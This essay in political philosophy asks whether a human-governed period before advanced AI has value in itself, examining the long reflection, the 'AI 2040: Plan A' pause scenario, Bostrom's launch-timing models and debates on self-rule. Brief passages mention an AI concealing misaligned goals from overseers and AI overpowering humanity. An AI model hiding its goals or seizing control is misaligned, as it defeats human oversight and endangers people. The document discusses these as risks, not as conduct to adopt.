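# The intrinsic value of a period of human government before advanced AI

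## What a period of human government before advanced AI would be

Advanced AI is AI that can outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, including governing, and superintelligence is a far stronger form of it. Several writers have proposed that humanity delay building such systems and first live under its own governments for some years, or some thousands of years. During this human-governed period, people and their institutions, rather than advanced AI, make the decisions that settle a society's course. The period ends with a handoff, the transfer of high-stakes decisions from people to AI systems. Few authors have discussed at length whether such a period would be worth having for its own sake, which is a question in ethics and political philosophy.

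Most people who recommend waiting to build superintelligence do so because they think a hurried one would be dangerous. Suppose, though, that people already know how to build a safe one. They can build it this year, or they can live under ordinary human governments for another century or two and then build the same machine, exactly as safe. Would they still have any reason to wait?

Philosophers would put this as a question about intrinsic value, which many of them call "final value": the worth a thing has for its own sake, apart from what it leads to. Instrumental value is the worth a thing has because of what it leads to. For someone who walks forty minutes to work, the walk has instrumental value because it gets them to the office and keeps them fit. Suppose they could arrive instantly, exactly as fit as the walk would have left them. If they would still rather walk, and have good reason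 to, the walk has intrinsic value as well. Someone who values the walk only for the arrival and the exercise would choose to arrive instantly.

People can see a period of human government before advanced AI in three ways. They can think it is good in itself, so that a world that skipped it would lack something even if everything afterwards went equally well. They can think it is good for its results, such as safer AI or wiser decisions about what to do with it. Or they can think it is only a delay, during which people go without cures and wealth they could have had. The period could be good both in itself and for its results, and a great many people could still die for lack of those cures.

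How much harm the delay does depends on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, the only interests that matter are those of people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. A century's delay is then a serious harm, because nearly everyone now alive would die before advanced AI could help them. On an impersonal view, people whose existence depends on what others choose matter too, and a century is short compared with the billions of years in which such people might live. The delay claim has had the most formal treatment, notably in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's models of when to launch superintelligence.

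Holding safety equal does not fully isolate the period's intrinsic value. A century of argument might change what people ask the superintelligence to do, and wiser instructions would be a result of the period, just as better safety engineering would. The comparison must therefore also hold constant the instructions and the future that follows from them. This matters because the best-known proposal for a very long wait is mostly about the instructions.

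### The long reflection

The long reflection is a proposed long period in which humanity works out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps, such as settling other star systems. The philosopher William MacAskill described it in interviews in the late 2010s, and fellow philosopher Toby Ord discussed it in his book *The Precipice* (2020). *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects MacAskill's statements about it up to then.

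MacAskill starts from past moral errors. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he defended slavery on the ground that some people could not live good lives without it. Careful, confident people have made moral errors this serious many times, so people today are probably making some too. Anyone about to determine the shape of civilisation for billions of years should therefore want more moral knowledge first, and should keep as many options open as possible while acquiring it.

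Under the proposal, humanity first reduces the risk of its own extinction to roughly zero, a condition MacAskill calls existential security. It then develops a society that reflects as well as it can and keeps its options open, ideally dealing with poverty and other obvious evils along the way. Perhaps ten billion people then spend ten thousand years debating what is of value, while nobody sets off to build any particular kind of interstellar civilisation. In a different interview, MacAskill suggests a million years. He compares this period to a person thinking for a while before committing to a career, and reckons that tens of thousands of years are like a few minutes' thought on the scale of the whole future. This comparison takes an impersonal view, since ten thousand years would not be brief for someone alive at the start. MacAskill hopes the debate would end in a goal that people with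 very different moral outlooks could share. Failing that, he can imagine a compromise in which part of civilisation pursues art and ordinary flourishing and other parts pursue pure bliss.

The role of AI in this period was never very clear. In the interviews, MacAskill seems to assume a good deal of AI. He goes along with one interviewer's sketch in which researchers solve the technical problem of controlling AI on the way to superintelligence, and the philosophy comes afterwards. But he also calls it reckless to tell obedient AIs to find out what is right and then do it. He would have the AIs produce arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while people keep the judgment about right and wrong or give it up gradually over a very long time.

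Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) proposed a related period, meant more for repairing human flaws than for thinking longer. In the comments in August 2026, Dai asked Ord whether the long reflection was supposed to happen before superintelligence, after it, or either. Ord replied that he had envisaged it before, and believed that MacAskill had too. Part of his reason is that humanity does not have to take the risk of developing superintelligence at all. In his view, a well-managed world would develop narrower and safer aids to thought, such as Wikipedia, theorem provers and Mathematica.

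Ord would ideally give the process thousands of years. His figure of millions of years is an upper bound, the point at which humanity would begin to lose an appreciable fraction of the future by waiting. He wants humanity to carry on, without a formal structure, the messy business of philosophy, politics, civil society and religion that has, in his view, improved human morality over three thousand years. Only radical steps such as superintelligence or a spread through the galaxy would have to wait, while other technology could continue. Ord says that the economist Robin Hanson, a critic of the idea, attacked a straw man on this point.

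Both versions fit the definition of a human-governed period because people make the decisions in each, although Ord's involves far less AI. Neither Ord nor MacAskill claims that the period would be good in itself. MacAskill calls the long reflection an "instrumental state", meant to find an answer and to stop anyone from acting on a wrong one. If humanity had the correct answer on the first day, with good grounds for trusting it, his stated reasons for the remaining ten thousand years would no longer apply. He also treats the process as a kind of experiment. If well-informed people with that much time failed to converge, he says, he would become more doubtful that there was a moral fact to find.

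Ord's version is a little harder to classify. He clearly admires the process he wants to continue, and someone could admire it for its own sake. But he argues for continuing it because it has worked and because, with enough time and the traps removed, "we should get there", so his argument depends on where the process leads.

Some people doubt the value of the long reflection even as a means to a better future. Lukas Gloor, in an article that MichaelA quotes, criticizes the argument that preventing extinction is valuable because wiser descendants can then decide what to do. Gloor says that if thoughtful and modest people are in charge of the future, most of the bad outcomes have already been avoided. The worrying outcomes are those in which events pass a point of no return and careful people never get control. Gloor grants that keeping options open has some value, but less than its advocates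 suppose. This objection concerns how much a long reflection would achieve and how likely anyone is to reach one. It doesn't address how valuable the period would be if it achieved nothing further.

### Plan A

The scenario "AI 2040: Plan A" describes a far shorter period in far more detail. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported it on the 9th. In its announcement, *AI 2040* (2026), the group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments act to slow AI down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

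Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how this would work. (Alexander, an essayist, wrote some of the scenario's text but speaks only for himself in the essay.) The two governments take joint control of the supply of AI chips. They also track down existing chips, of which the group thinks they could find 98.5 per cent, and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. Neither can then train a dangerous system on a large scale without the other noticing, so they can raise the permitted level of AI together. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo describes two real halts. One lasts about six months in 2029, while inspectors set up their equipment. The other comes in the 2030s, when AIs match top human experts and going further would mean losing the ability to control them.

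During that second halt, enormous numbers of these AIs work in guarded data centres on alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals people intend it to have. The handoff takes place around 2040, once everyone is very sure of the answer. In Alexander's description, AIs get the "sovereignty layer" of government and people keep the "policy layer". An American president or a Chinese leader still makes day-to-day decisions, but an aligned AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses if one of them attempts a coup or tries to launch the missiles for no reason.

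The group's main reason for waiting is that alignment takes time. Kokotajlo worries about failures that nobody can see until it is too late, because a clever enough AI with the wrong goals might understand its situation and conceal them. He also expects researchers to have to stop and start again several times between present systems and superintelligence. He doubts that a decade would be enough if humans did the research alone, but finds a few years plausible with a billion trustworthy AIs working at a hundred times human speed. If alignment is still unsolved after that, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely. He also has political reasons for waiting. A slower pace lets more companies and countries catch up, so that no single president or chief executive commands the only army of AIs, and it gives the public time to find out what values developers are putting into their AIs.

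Moral reflection gets less attention. In the Alignment Forum discussion *AI 2040 Plan A* (2026), one author concedes that making AIs competent at philosophy may be very hard and wishes the group had thought about it more carefully. The author hopes that by then many people will have had access to roughly human-level AIs for many years and made progress with them.

Then there are the reasons for not waiting too long, and Alexander lists four:

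- Agreements between rivals break down. The START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades and then lapsed, and if the AI deal lapses with nothing to show for it, the race starts again.
- Somebody may be cheating. A secret project with the missing 1.5 per cent of chips would need somewhat more than a decade, by the group's estimate, to reach an intelligence explosion, the runaway stage at which AIs rapidly improve AI.
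- Chips and algorithms keep getting better. Eventually a university's hardware would be enough to train a dangerous system, and preventing that could take authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown.
- Other dangers pile up in the meantime, among them nuclear war, engineered pandemics and falling birth rates. As alignment research goes on, the risk from AI shrinks while the risk from doing without it grows, and past the point where they cross further waiting does harm. Alexander puts that point decades away, not centuries. This consideration did not make it into the scenario's main text.

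Ord would wait thousands of years and the AI Futures Project about fourteen, mostly because they disagree about whether people can keep a dangerous technology from advancing. Ord assumes that humanity makes itself safe first and reflects afterwards. The AI Futures Project doubts that any agreement would last long enough for that. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* (2026) quotes the scenario's advice that readers who expect a deal to be stable should lean towards "Plan S", a complete stop to frontier development. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that evidence of deals lasting for decades would be a strong argument for something closer to Plan S. Neither side has argued that the years of human government are themselves worth more or less than the other supposes.

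If the group had a safe superintelligence today, with power over it fairly spread and its instructions settled, hardly anything in the group's published reasoning would give it a reason to wait until tomorrow. Policymaking is a possible exception. Alexander says only that fully aligned AIs would let people go on making policy; he does not argue that people would make it better than the AIs would. Perhaps the AIs would allow this simply because they obey human wishes. But if people would wish to keep that job even when machines could do it better, some of them presumably value doing it.

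### How ordinary the government would be

In Plan A, people hold every office through the 2030s, but little else about the decade resembles the thought experiment's extra century or two of ordinary government. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work, and economic output roughly doubles each year. Voters, politicians and journalists consult AI forecasters about which policies will turn out well, and Alexander credits these advisers with reviving a stagnant political system. Kokotajlo expects today's political factions to break up and new ones to form, some of them around ideas that AIs came up with.

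*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critic's post, extends the point to citizens. People would use AI to start businesses and design products, and anyone running for office would use it to plan the campaign. The critic also complains that relations between governments would be too much like today's. The scenario contains no procedure for settling disputes over which kinds of AI training to ban. When a Chinese company makes an alarming advance in 2031, the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until one gives way, and in general the countries with the most bargaining power decide. One of the scenario's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be a significant improvement on the status quo, and invited the critic to propose a better one.

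By the definition, all of this still counts as human government. A minister who takes good advice is governing, and rulers have always had advisers who knew more than they did. It is harder to say the minister is governing when the adviser is nearly always right and the minister cannot follow its reasoning, because the minister may then be doing little more than approving the adviser's decisions. Someone who cares only about results has no reason to object if those decisions are right, but anyone who thinks the period is good in itself because people are deciding for themselves has strong reason to. They would find a clearer case of people deciding for themselves in Ord's centuries of argument, aided by Wikipedia and theorem provers, than in Plan A's decade of expert machines. MacAskill's arrangement, in which AIs argue and people judge, falls somewhere between the two.

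The end of the period raises a similar difficulty. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports that Richard Ngo, who helped to critique the scenario, would prefer a slower handoff than the one it depicts. Mowshowitz would too, and he says the scenario's authors would as well. A reader's review, *Plan A by AI 2040* (2026), observes that the authors seem careful never to call the 2040 handover wise. These writers mostly seem to want more time in order to be more certain that the AIs are safe, which is different from believing that the time is valuable in itself.

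Kokotajlo also doubts that AIs thinking a hundred times faster than people would pack centuries of social change into a year. In his view, people would still think at their usual speed and society can only change as fast as they do, though AI assistants would hurry them along. Both forms of the simulation objection depend on the difference between calendar time, as measured by clocks in the outside world, and subjective time, as lived by the people concerned. The first is that a superintelligence could compute how the human-governed period would have turned out, so nobody would need to live through it. The second is that people could live through all of it as emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains detailed enough to think and act as those people would. Emulations running a hundred times faster than people would live through a century of self-government in one calendar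 year.

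## Models that count the period as a delay

Nick Bostrom has twice calculated what is lost by waiting for very powerful technology, once counting everyone who might ever live and once counting only people alive today. Neither calculation includes human government, and in both the years before the technology arrives are time to get through as safely or as quickly as possible. Anyone who thinks those years are good in themselves has to add that value to the calculations or explain why it doesn't belong there.

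### The cost to people who might live

Stars radiate energy into empty space that an advanced civilisation could use to support happy people. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argues that each year's delay in settling other star systems therefore loses all the lives that the year's energy could have supported. To estimate the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, he assumes about 10^13 stars, each powering computers that perform 10^42 operations a second. If simulating a human brain takes 10^17 operations a second, these computers could support 10^38 simulated people at once. If a life lasts about a century, a century's delay loses 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. For readers who doubt that simulated people would count, he also considers ten billion biological people around each star, which gives 10^23 people and a loss of more than ten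 trillion lives per second.

These numbers seem to call for the greatest possible hurry, but Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years. Any delay that people could realistically cause is tiny by comparison, whereas extinction loses everything. Suppose the settled future would last a billion years. One per cent of that is ten million years, so cutting the risk of extinction by a single percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, which is about the figure he gives. By the same arithmetic, a century's delay is worth having if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten million. (Many later writers use "astronomical waste" to mean the cost of extinction, according to *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry for the Effective Altruism Forum. In the original paper it meant the cost of delay.)

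Someone who accepts this reasoning values waiting only instrumentally, so they would accept a century's delay for a safer superintelligence but not even a second's delay for one that is exactly as safe. Suppose that building superintelligence now would start the settlement of space a century sooner. The extra century of human government might contain ten billion people at any one time. Even on the biological figure, the delay would forgo 10^23 lives, or ten trillion for each person who lives under human government during that century.

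Bostrom allows that noble character, meaningful relationships and the appreciation of beauty matter as well as happiness, and argues that his conclusion stands as long as value adds up across people and doesn't depend on when it occurs. If self-government is one more thing that makes a life go well, it meets both conditions, and the value of enough later lives outweighs it. Someone defending self-government would do better to deny one of the conditions, perhaps by arguing that a species that governed itself until it was ready has something that no quantity of later lives could supply. But Bostrom needs only a significant part of what matters to add up in this way, so the defender must also explain why that part doesn't outweigh the rest.

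Even if the superintelligence is equally safe whenever people build it, the century of waiting may be dangerous. If nuclear war or an engineered pandemic had a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity during that century, and a superintelligence would have prevented it, then by the same arithmetic the loss would equal ten million years of delay. On the impersonal view, the lost time is negligible compared with the hazards that come with it. MacAskill therefore has good reason to want existential security before the long reflection begins.

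### The cost to people alive today

A person-affecting view changes the answer. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone with such a view would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he analyzes this tradeoff, adopting the person-affecting view throughout and setting aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as digital minds and the possibility that people already live in a simulation.

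He objects to comparing the building of superintelligence to Russian roulette. People who play Russian roulette would be safe if they put the gun down, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient faces a small risk of death every day and will eventually die. The patient can also postpone the operation in the hope of a better surgeon, and has to decide how long to wait.

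In Bostrom's simplest model, x is the chance that a launch kills everyone, m0 is the fraction of people who die each year before advanced AI, and m1 is the fraction who die each year after a successful launch. The weights q0 and q1 represent how good a year of life is before and after AI. If the death rate stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by that rate. Bostrom assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, so m0 is 1/40. He supposes that medicine after AI could hold everyone at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years, so m1 is 1/1,400.

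Without superintelligence, a person can expect to live 40 more years, each worth q0. With an immediate launch, they have a 1 − x chance of living 1,400 more years, each worth q1. If q0 and q1 are equal, launching gives the longer expected life whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If superintelligence would give them only 60 more years, the cut-off falls to 33 per cent.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he chose the figure of 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily", to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. He also said it would be misleading to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable on this basis, because the model leaves so much out.

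The next model lets safety research reduce the risk by a fixed fraction each year. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth annually, the best plan for existing people is to wait about eight months and launch at a risk of nearly 19 per cent. By then, another year of research would remove about two percentage points of risk, but about 2 per cent of people would die that year who would otherwise have survived the launch. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best wait is 9.4 years. Very fast research favours an early launch because the work is soon done, and very slow research does too because waiting reduces the risk so little.

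Bostrom then adds a discount rate, which makes each year of life count for less the further off it is. At 3 per cent a year, most of the 1,400 years hardly matter, so people have less to gain from a launch. With a 50 per cent risk that falls by only a thousandth each year, discounting changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 142 years. In the most extreme case he considers, the best wait is 825 years. These waits are long because people in the model care less about the distant future. They place no value on the wait itself, as defenders of human government might, even though the defenders might want periods of this length. If life after AI is twice as good as life now, the best wait falls from 142 years to zero in the first case and from 825 to 335 in the second.

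The best pause is shorter in the more realistic models. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of becoming superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and get its help. He supposes that risk first falls at 70 per cent a year for a few months, then at 25 per cent for a year, and slowly after that. The best pause at that stage usually lasts from a few months to a few years. If people can also choose how fast to reach that stage, hurrying is often best. In one case with a starting risk of 50 per cent and a capable system five years away, they would rush through those five years, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years sooner than if they had neither hurried nor paused.

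Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause comes late, like the second halt in Plan A, but people would deliberately shorten the years of human government before it. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that the models don't support any particular policy on their own. A badly run pause could, for example, push the work into secret military programmes or become a permanent ban. The best date also differs from person to person, because the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose.

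### What self-government would have to be worth

The paper does not address whether it is good for people to be governed by people. If a year under human government is better for that reason, q0 should be higher, and the formulas show how high it would have to be to justify waiting.

Suppose that safety research has stopped making progress, so the risk is x whenever people launch. They consider waiting one more year. Everyone gets an extra year worth q0. In return, one person in 40 dies during the year and misses the launch, losing a 1 − x chance of 1,400 years worth q1 each. Spread over the whole population, that loss is

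(1/40) × (1 − x) × 1,400 × q1 = 35(1 − x) × q1.

Waiting therefore pays only if q0/q1 is greater than 35(1 − x). The survivors lose nothing by the delay, because with a constant death rate they still have 1,400 years ahead of them whenever the launch comes. (People who die partway through the year enjoy only part of it, but correcting for this shrinks the gain and the loss by the same proportion.)

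If life after AI lasts 60 years, the same steps give (1/40) × (1 − x) × 60 × q1, so a year before AI must be only 1.5(1 − x) times as good as a year after it. Discounting adds the discount rate to both death rates, so the 35 becomes (0.025 + 0.03)/(0.0007 + 0.03), or about 1.8. The table gives this bar for each case.

| Risk of catastrophe at launch | 1,400 years of life after AI | 60 years of life after AI | 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year |
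|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 31.5 | 1.35 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 17.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 3.5 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

The top row is the thought experiment, in which the machine is safe. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years, a year of human government would have to be 35 times as good as a year without it, which hardly anyone could believe. With a life expectancy of 60 years, it would have to be 1.5 times as good, and a committed democrat might well think it is. The assumed life extension accounts for most of the increase in the required ratio, since raising life expectancy from 60 years to 1,400 multiplies the ratio by 23, while removing a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe only doubles it.

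Better health and greater wealth after AI would further increase the value self-government would need to have. If they made a year twice as good in ordinary ways, self-government would have to be worth 69 times as much as everything else in a present-day year. With 60 years of life, it would have to be worth twice as much as everything else.

Safety progress does little to change this. When the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth a year, the best wait was eight months. By the formula in Bostrom's appendix, doubling the value of life under human government lengthens that wait to eleven and a half months, and multiplying it by ten lengthens it to 3.6 years. If life after AI lasts only 60 years, the best wait is almost eleven years even with no bonus for self-government. In that case, if a year before AI is at least 1.5 times as good as a year after it, the best choice is never to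 launch.

The third column suggests a way to resist the conclusion. The figure of 35 depends on caring as much about the 900th year of one's life as about the next one. One could reject that by discounting later years, but this is controversial because many philosophers think the timing of a good thing should not affect its worth. Bostrom discusses another reason to reject it, the "full cup" view that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living far beyond that age adds little. He thinks people find this view plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, and that it would lose its appeal if everyone and their friends were young and healthy. Someone who imagined such a life and still held the view could set the bar much lower than 35.

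The bar would also fall, to 1 − x, if doctors found a way to stop ageing without superintelligence, because m0 would fall to m1. A year before a perfectly safe launch would then only have to be better than a year after it. In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom agreed that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, a person-affecting view would favour a much slower pace.

Nothing in the model without safety progress changes from one year to the next, so if waiting one year is worthwhile, waiting forever is too. Valuing self-government by putting a weight on years can therefore never justify governing ourselves for two centuries and then handing over. To justify that, later years of human government would have to be worth less than earlier ones, or something else would have to change over time.

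Someone who still wants a century of human government can use these models to see how much the wait would reduce the life expectancy of people now alive. With perfectly safe superintelligence and ordinary death rates, waiting a century reduces it from 1,400 years to about 152. If superintelligence would extend life expectancy only to 60 years, the same wait reduces it from 60 to about 42. The deaths depend on calendar time, so the loss would be different if people could live through the century as fast emulations.

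### What the weight leaves out

Multiplying years of life by a quality weight works for things that improve a person's year, such as health, but works poorly for goods that belong to a society. A country's independence may have value that isn't the sum of its pleasant effects on citizens, and that value doesn't obviously double when the population does. The method also values each year separately, so it would miss any value that lies in a people settling its own affairs over generations and bringing that to a conclusion.

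The person-affecting view makes the model a worse fit. At the model's death rates, only about 8 per cent of the people alive at the start would still be alive after a century. Most of the people governing themselves in the later decades would have been born during the wait, and the model does not count their lives. Its assumptions therefore exclude most of the good that defenders of human government as a project of many generations have in mind.

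Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objected more broadly in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years does not include. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit also complained that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's own preferences, as though a planner decided when to operate.

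Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He thought that AI could do a lot to help people understand the world, by explaining things better and perhaps by enhancing their minds. Most technology and, to some extent, most institutions are already black boxes to most people, and even experts lack a complete theory of physics. He also denied that the analysis takes the decision away from anyone, since a patient can decide whether to have surgery and still want somebody to work out the odds.

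The reply succeeds if what people want is knowledge. A superintelligence might explain a tax law much better than any minister does now. But people may want the practical understanding that those who run a small town have because they made its arrangements and could change them. A perfect explanation of somebody else's decision doesn't provide that. Present institutions don't give most people much of this understanding either, so Bostrom is right that the status quo is a weak example. The wish for it is at best a reason to want a certain kind of human government.

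Another critic wanted the calculation to include great achievements in art, music and science, and reported Bostrom's answer that "if we survive, there will be plenty of time for guitars and crayons." The critic took this as a reason to put survival first. Bostrom's answer assumes that music made after superintelligence would be worth as much as music made before it. Many people would agree, since amateurs still play chess even though computers beat them. But someone who values the human-governed period for its own sake may think that a discovery or a constitution is worth less when a machine could have supplied a better one on request, and that having more time wouldn't change this.

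Oliver Habryka objected to the starting point, arguing that existing people care a great deal about humanity's future and that ignoring this concern settles the answer in advance. He said the same framework would have implied that earlier generations should gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he was examining one part of a more complicated ethics and would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He added that governments behave more as if they served current citizens than everyone who might ever exist.

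To test how much depends on pure self-interest, one commenter rebuilt the model with safety progress and supposed that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. For the 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth a year, the launch moved from eight months to eleven years, and people could still expect to live about 1,000 years. The calculation is the same whatever the sacrifice is for, so it also applies to someone who would make it for the sake of human government. If the AI is already perfectly safe, giving up 10 per cent delays the launch by a little over four years, and giving up half delays it by about 29. This is a more natural way than q0 to represent a good that belongs to a society, because it measures how much life expectancy people would give up for the good without treating the good as a feature of each year they live.

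### Barnett's challenge to the case for delay

Bostrom's 2003 argument is the main source of a view common among effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can. On this view, reducing the risk of extinction matters overwhelmingly and slower AI development reduces that risk, so slower development is worth the losses to people now alive. In 2025 Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued that this case for delay is less utilitarian than it looks.

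An AI that killed or overpowered humanity might go on to build a civilisation across the galaxy, whereas an asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave the universe empty. If the members of that civilisation were conscious and their lives went well, a utilitarian would have to count them, since utilitarians give no special weight to a species or to being made of flesh. Only some of the astronomical number of future lives would then be at stake. Anyone who treats an AI takeover as the loss of nearly all future value must assume that AI lives would be worth much less than human ones, and Barnett thinks that advocates of delay seldom argue for this. He suspects that they are really attached to the human species itself.

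Barnett leaves open the possibility of a utilitarian case for delay. Someone might make that case by showing that AIs would probably feel nothing, or that they would fill the universe with suffering. He also thinks it would be bad if everybody died. His concern for existing people is part of why he wants faster progress, since a delay would make them miss new medical treatments.

The most direct reply is that uncertainty about AI minds is already a utilitarian reason for caution. People know that human lives can be worth living. They don't know whether an AI feels anything, and a substantial chance that it doesn't lowers the expected value of a universe full of AIs. Barnett answers that AI lives might also be far better than human ones. That is possible, but it doesn't follow that the two possibilities balance. Barnett has no more evidence that they do than his opponents have for their pessimism,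 and it would be strange to base an irreversible decision on that assumption when waiting might bring better evidence.

Another critic agreed that they cared about human values and saw nothing wrong with it. The critic argued that people can only judge the future by what they care about. Their grandchildren will share most of it, while an AI with other goals may share almost none, so Barnett's comparison with the ordinary turnover of generations fails. The critic added that the living have obligations to past and future generations, and no right to trade away the next generation's influence. Barnett replied that human writings and training methods will shape future AIs, so they will not be random minds. He also asked whose values count as "human values", given how much people disagree. This may be a good defence of delay, but the critic largely concedes Barnett's point, because an impartial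 utilitarian has no special loyalty to the values people happen to have.

Considering only existing people, Barnett and his critic disagreed about how much risk a pause would remove. Barnett supposed that a ten-year pause would halve a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe. If about 68 million people die each year and AI could have saved them, the pause would lead to 680 million deaths, or 8.3 per cent of the world's population, to remove a 1 per cent risk. His critic agreed that if future lives count for nothing, pausing is bad on utilitarian grounds when it removes less than about one percentage point of risk per year, but expected it to remove more. Barnett's death toll is also an upper limit, because new treatments take years to reach everybody.

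Barnett was writing about delay as protection against a dangerous AI. A safe AI would not replace humanity, and a utilitarian who expects good things from it has no reason to wait. His diagnosis still matters here, because a defender of human government could openly hold the attachment he finds hidden in arguments about safety. But that attachment would have to be to more than the survival of the human species, which a safe superintelligence would provide from the first day. Waiting another century makes sense only to someone who also wants people to be in charge.

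### The harms that continue in the meantime

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. At that rate, more than six billion people would die during a century of human government. Bostrom also mentions widespread suffering among humans and animals. There would presumably be wars too, as there have been in every century so far.

These harms count against the period in different ways. Deaths from old age make the century worse than an alternative in which a superintelligence cures ageing, but they don't show that the century would be bad in itself, since most people who die at eighty have had lives worth living. Wars and cruelty do more damage to the case for human government because they are partly the result of how people use their power to decide. It is hard to value people making their own decisions without also counting what they decide.

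Bostrom's models count only human beings and assign a positive weight to life before AI, so an extra year before the launch always adds some value, even if the alternative would add more. Someone who also counts farmed animals, and thinks their suffering matters nearly as much as similar suffering in people, could easily conclude that an ordinary year contains more bad than good. Self-government might still be valuable in such a year, and so be a reason to wait, but other reasons would outweigh it.

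Whether the animals' suffering is a reason to hurry depends on what would happen to them after the handoff. A safe superintelligence might develop meat that needs no animals, and people might be glad to switch. But it might also do as people ask, and if they asked for cheap meat from farmed animals, the farms would remain.

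## Whether self-government is good apart from its results

A foreign empire could govern a conquered country extremely well while giving the inhabitants no say. Its courts could be honest and its taxes fair, and its officials could care about the inhabitants and make better decisions than local politicians would. Many people think something would still be wrong with this arrangement, even if nobody went hungry or to prison unjustly, and political philosophers disagree about what that might be.

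A safe superintelligence would resemble this empire in that it would come from outside ordinary political life and govern people better than they could govern themselves. If people have an objection to the empire that holds however good its results are, they may have the same objection to the superintelligence. A period of human government would then have some value apart from what it led to, because people living in it would not yet suffer that wrong. But philosophers developed the main arguments with human rulers in mind, and some don't apply as easily to AI.

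### The benevolent colonial ruler

Richard Arneson, in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), denies that people have a complaint merely because they don't govern themselves. He regards democracy as a tool that people should keep if it produces more just results than the alternatives. Voting gives each citizen a little power over everyone else, and Arneson thinks nobody has a basic right to power over other people. He would not object to an empire that really protected people's rights better than self-government over the long run.

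Someone with this view can still condemn actual colonial rule, which was often violent and exploitative. They can also explain why the benevolent empire makes people uneasy. Rulers who answer to nobody seldom stay benevolent, and people may find it hard to forget this during a thought experiment. In 1960 the UN General Assembly declared that a lack of political or economic preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". This rule fits a belief in the intrinsic value of self-rule, but a person who cared only about results might also adopt it, because the colonial powers judged who was prepared.

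Thomas Christiano's *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) defends the opposite view. Christiano holds that a just society must treat its members as equals in a way they can all see. People disagree about justice and make mistakes, and they usually understand their own interests better than other people's. So when officials overrule someone's judgment, however kindly, that person has good reason to think their interests count for less. An equal vote is a public sign that everyone's interests count equally. The subjects of the benevolent empire lack this sign and can see that only the officials' judgment counts.

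In *Rule Over None II* (2014), Niko Kolodny argues that people have a claim not to be subordinate to others, and that democracy satisfies it by giving everyone an equal opportunity to influence political decisions. A servant is subordinate even to a kind master, and the empire's subjects are in a similar position.

Anna Stilz, in *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015), doubts that equal votes are enough. An empire could annex a colony and let its people vote in imperial elections on the same terms as everyone else. They would be the formal equals of their former rulers, but many independence movements would have refused the offer. Stilz concludes that people have an interest in making their institutions as well as in being treated justly by them. They need to be able to see those institutions as their own joint work and to cooperate in them willingly, which colonial rule prevents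 even when it is fair.

Annexation is a difficult case for Arneson too. He could point to some harm to the annexed people, such as having distant legislators who know little about them, but the example can always be changed so that the legislators are well informed. If people still object after every such harm is removed, the intrinsic view becomes more plausible. Their objection doesn't prove it, because an aversion learned from real empires could easily survive in cases where the reasons for it are absent.

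### Whether an AI can be a superior

Kolodny's argument is the hardest to transfer to AI. It concerns subordination to another person, and people have no such complaint against things that merely have power over them. A drought can ruin a farmer without making the farmer anyone's inferior. If a superintelligence has no more inner life than a drought, the people it governs might all be equals with nobody above them, since they would all equally lack influence over its decisions.

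Government by AI could easily bring back human superiors. If a company can change the AI's instructions, its directors rank above everyone else. If developers choose its values and then give up control, they have still decided how other people will live. Pope Leo XIV raised a similar worry in his first encyclical, writing that "a more moral AI is not enough" if a few people determine its morality (News, *Pope Leo calls for vigilant approach to artificial intelligence*, 2026). But most of Kolodny's complaint disappears when everyone has had an equal say in the instructions and nobody can change them alone.

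The AI could itself be the superior if it is a person, with experiences and interests of its own. People who think AIs are conscious, and so might welcome them as fellow citizens, therefore have more reason to feel subordinate to an AI ruler than people who consider it a tool.

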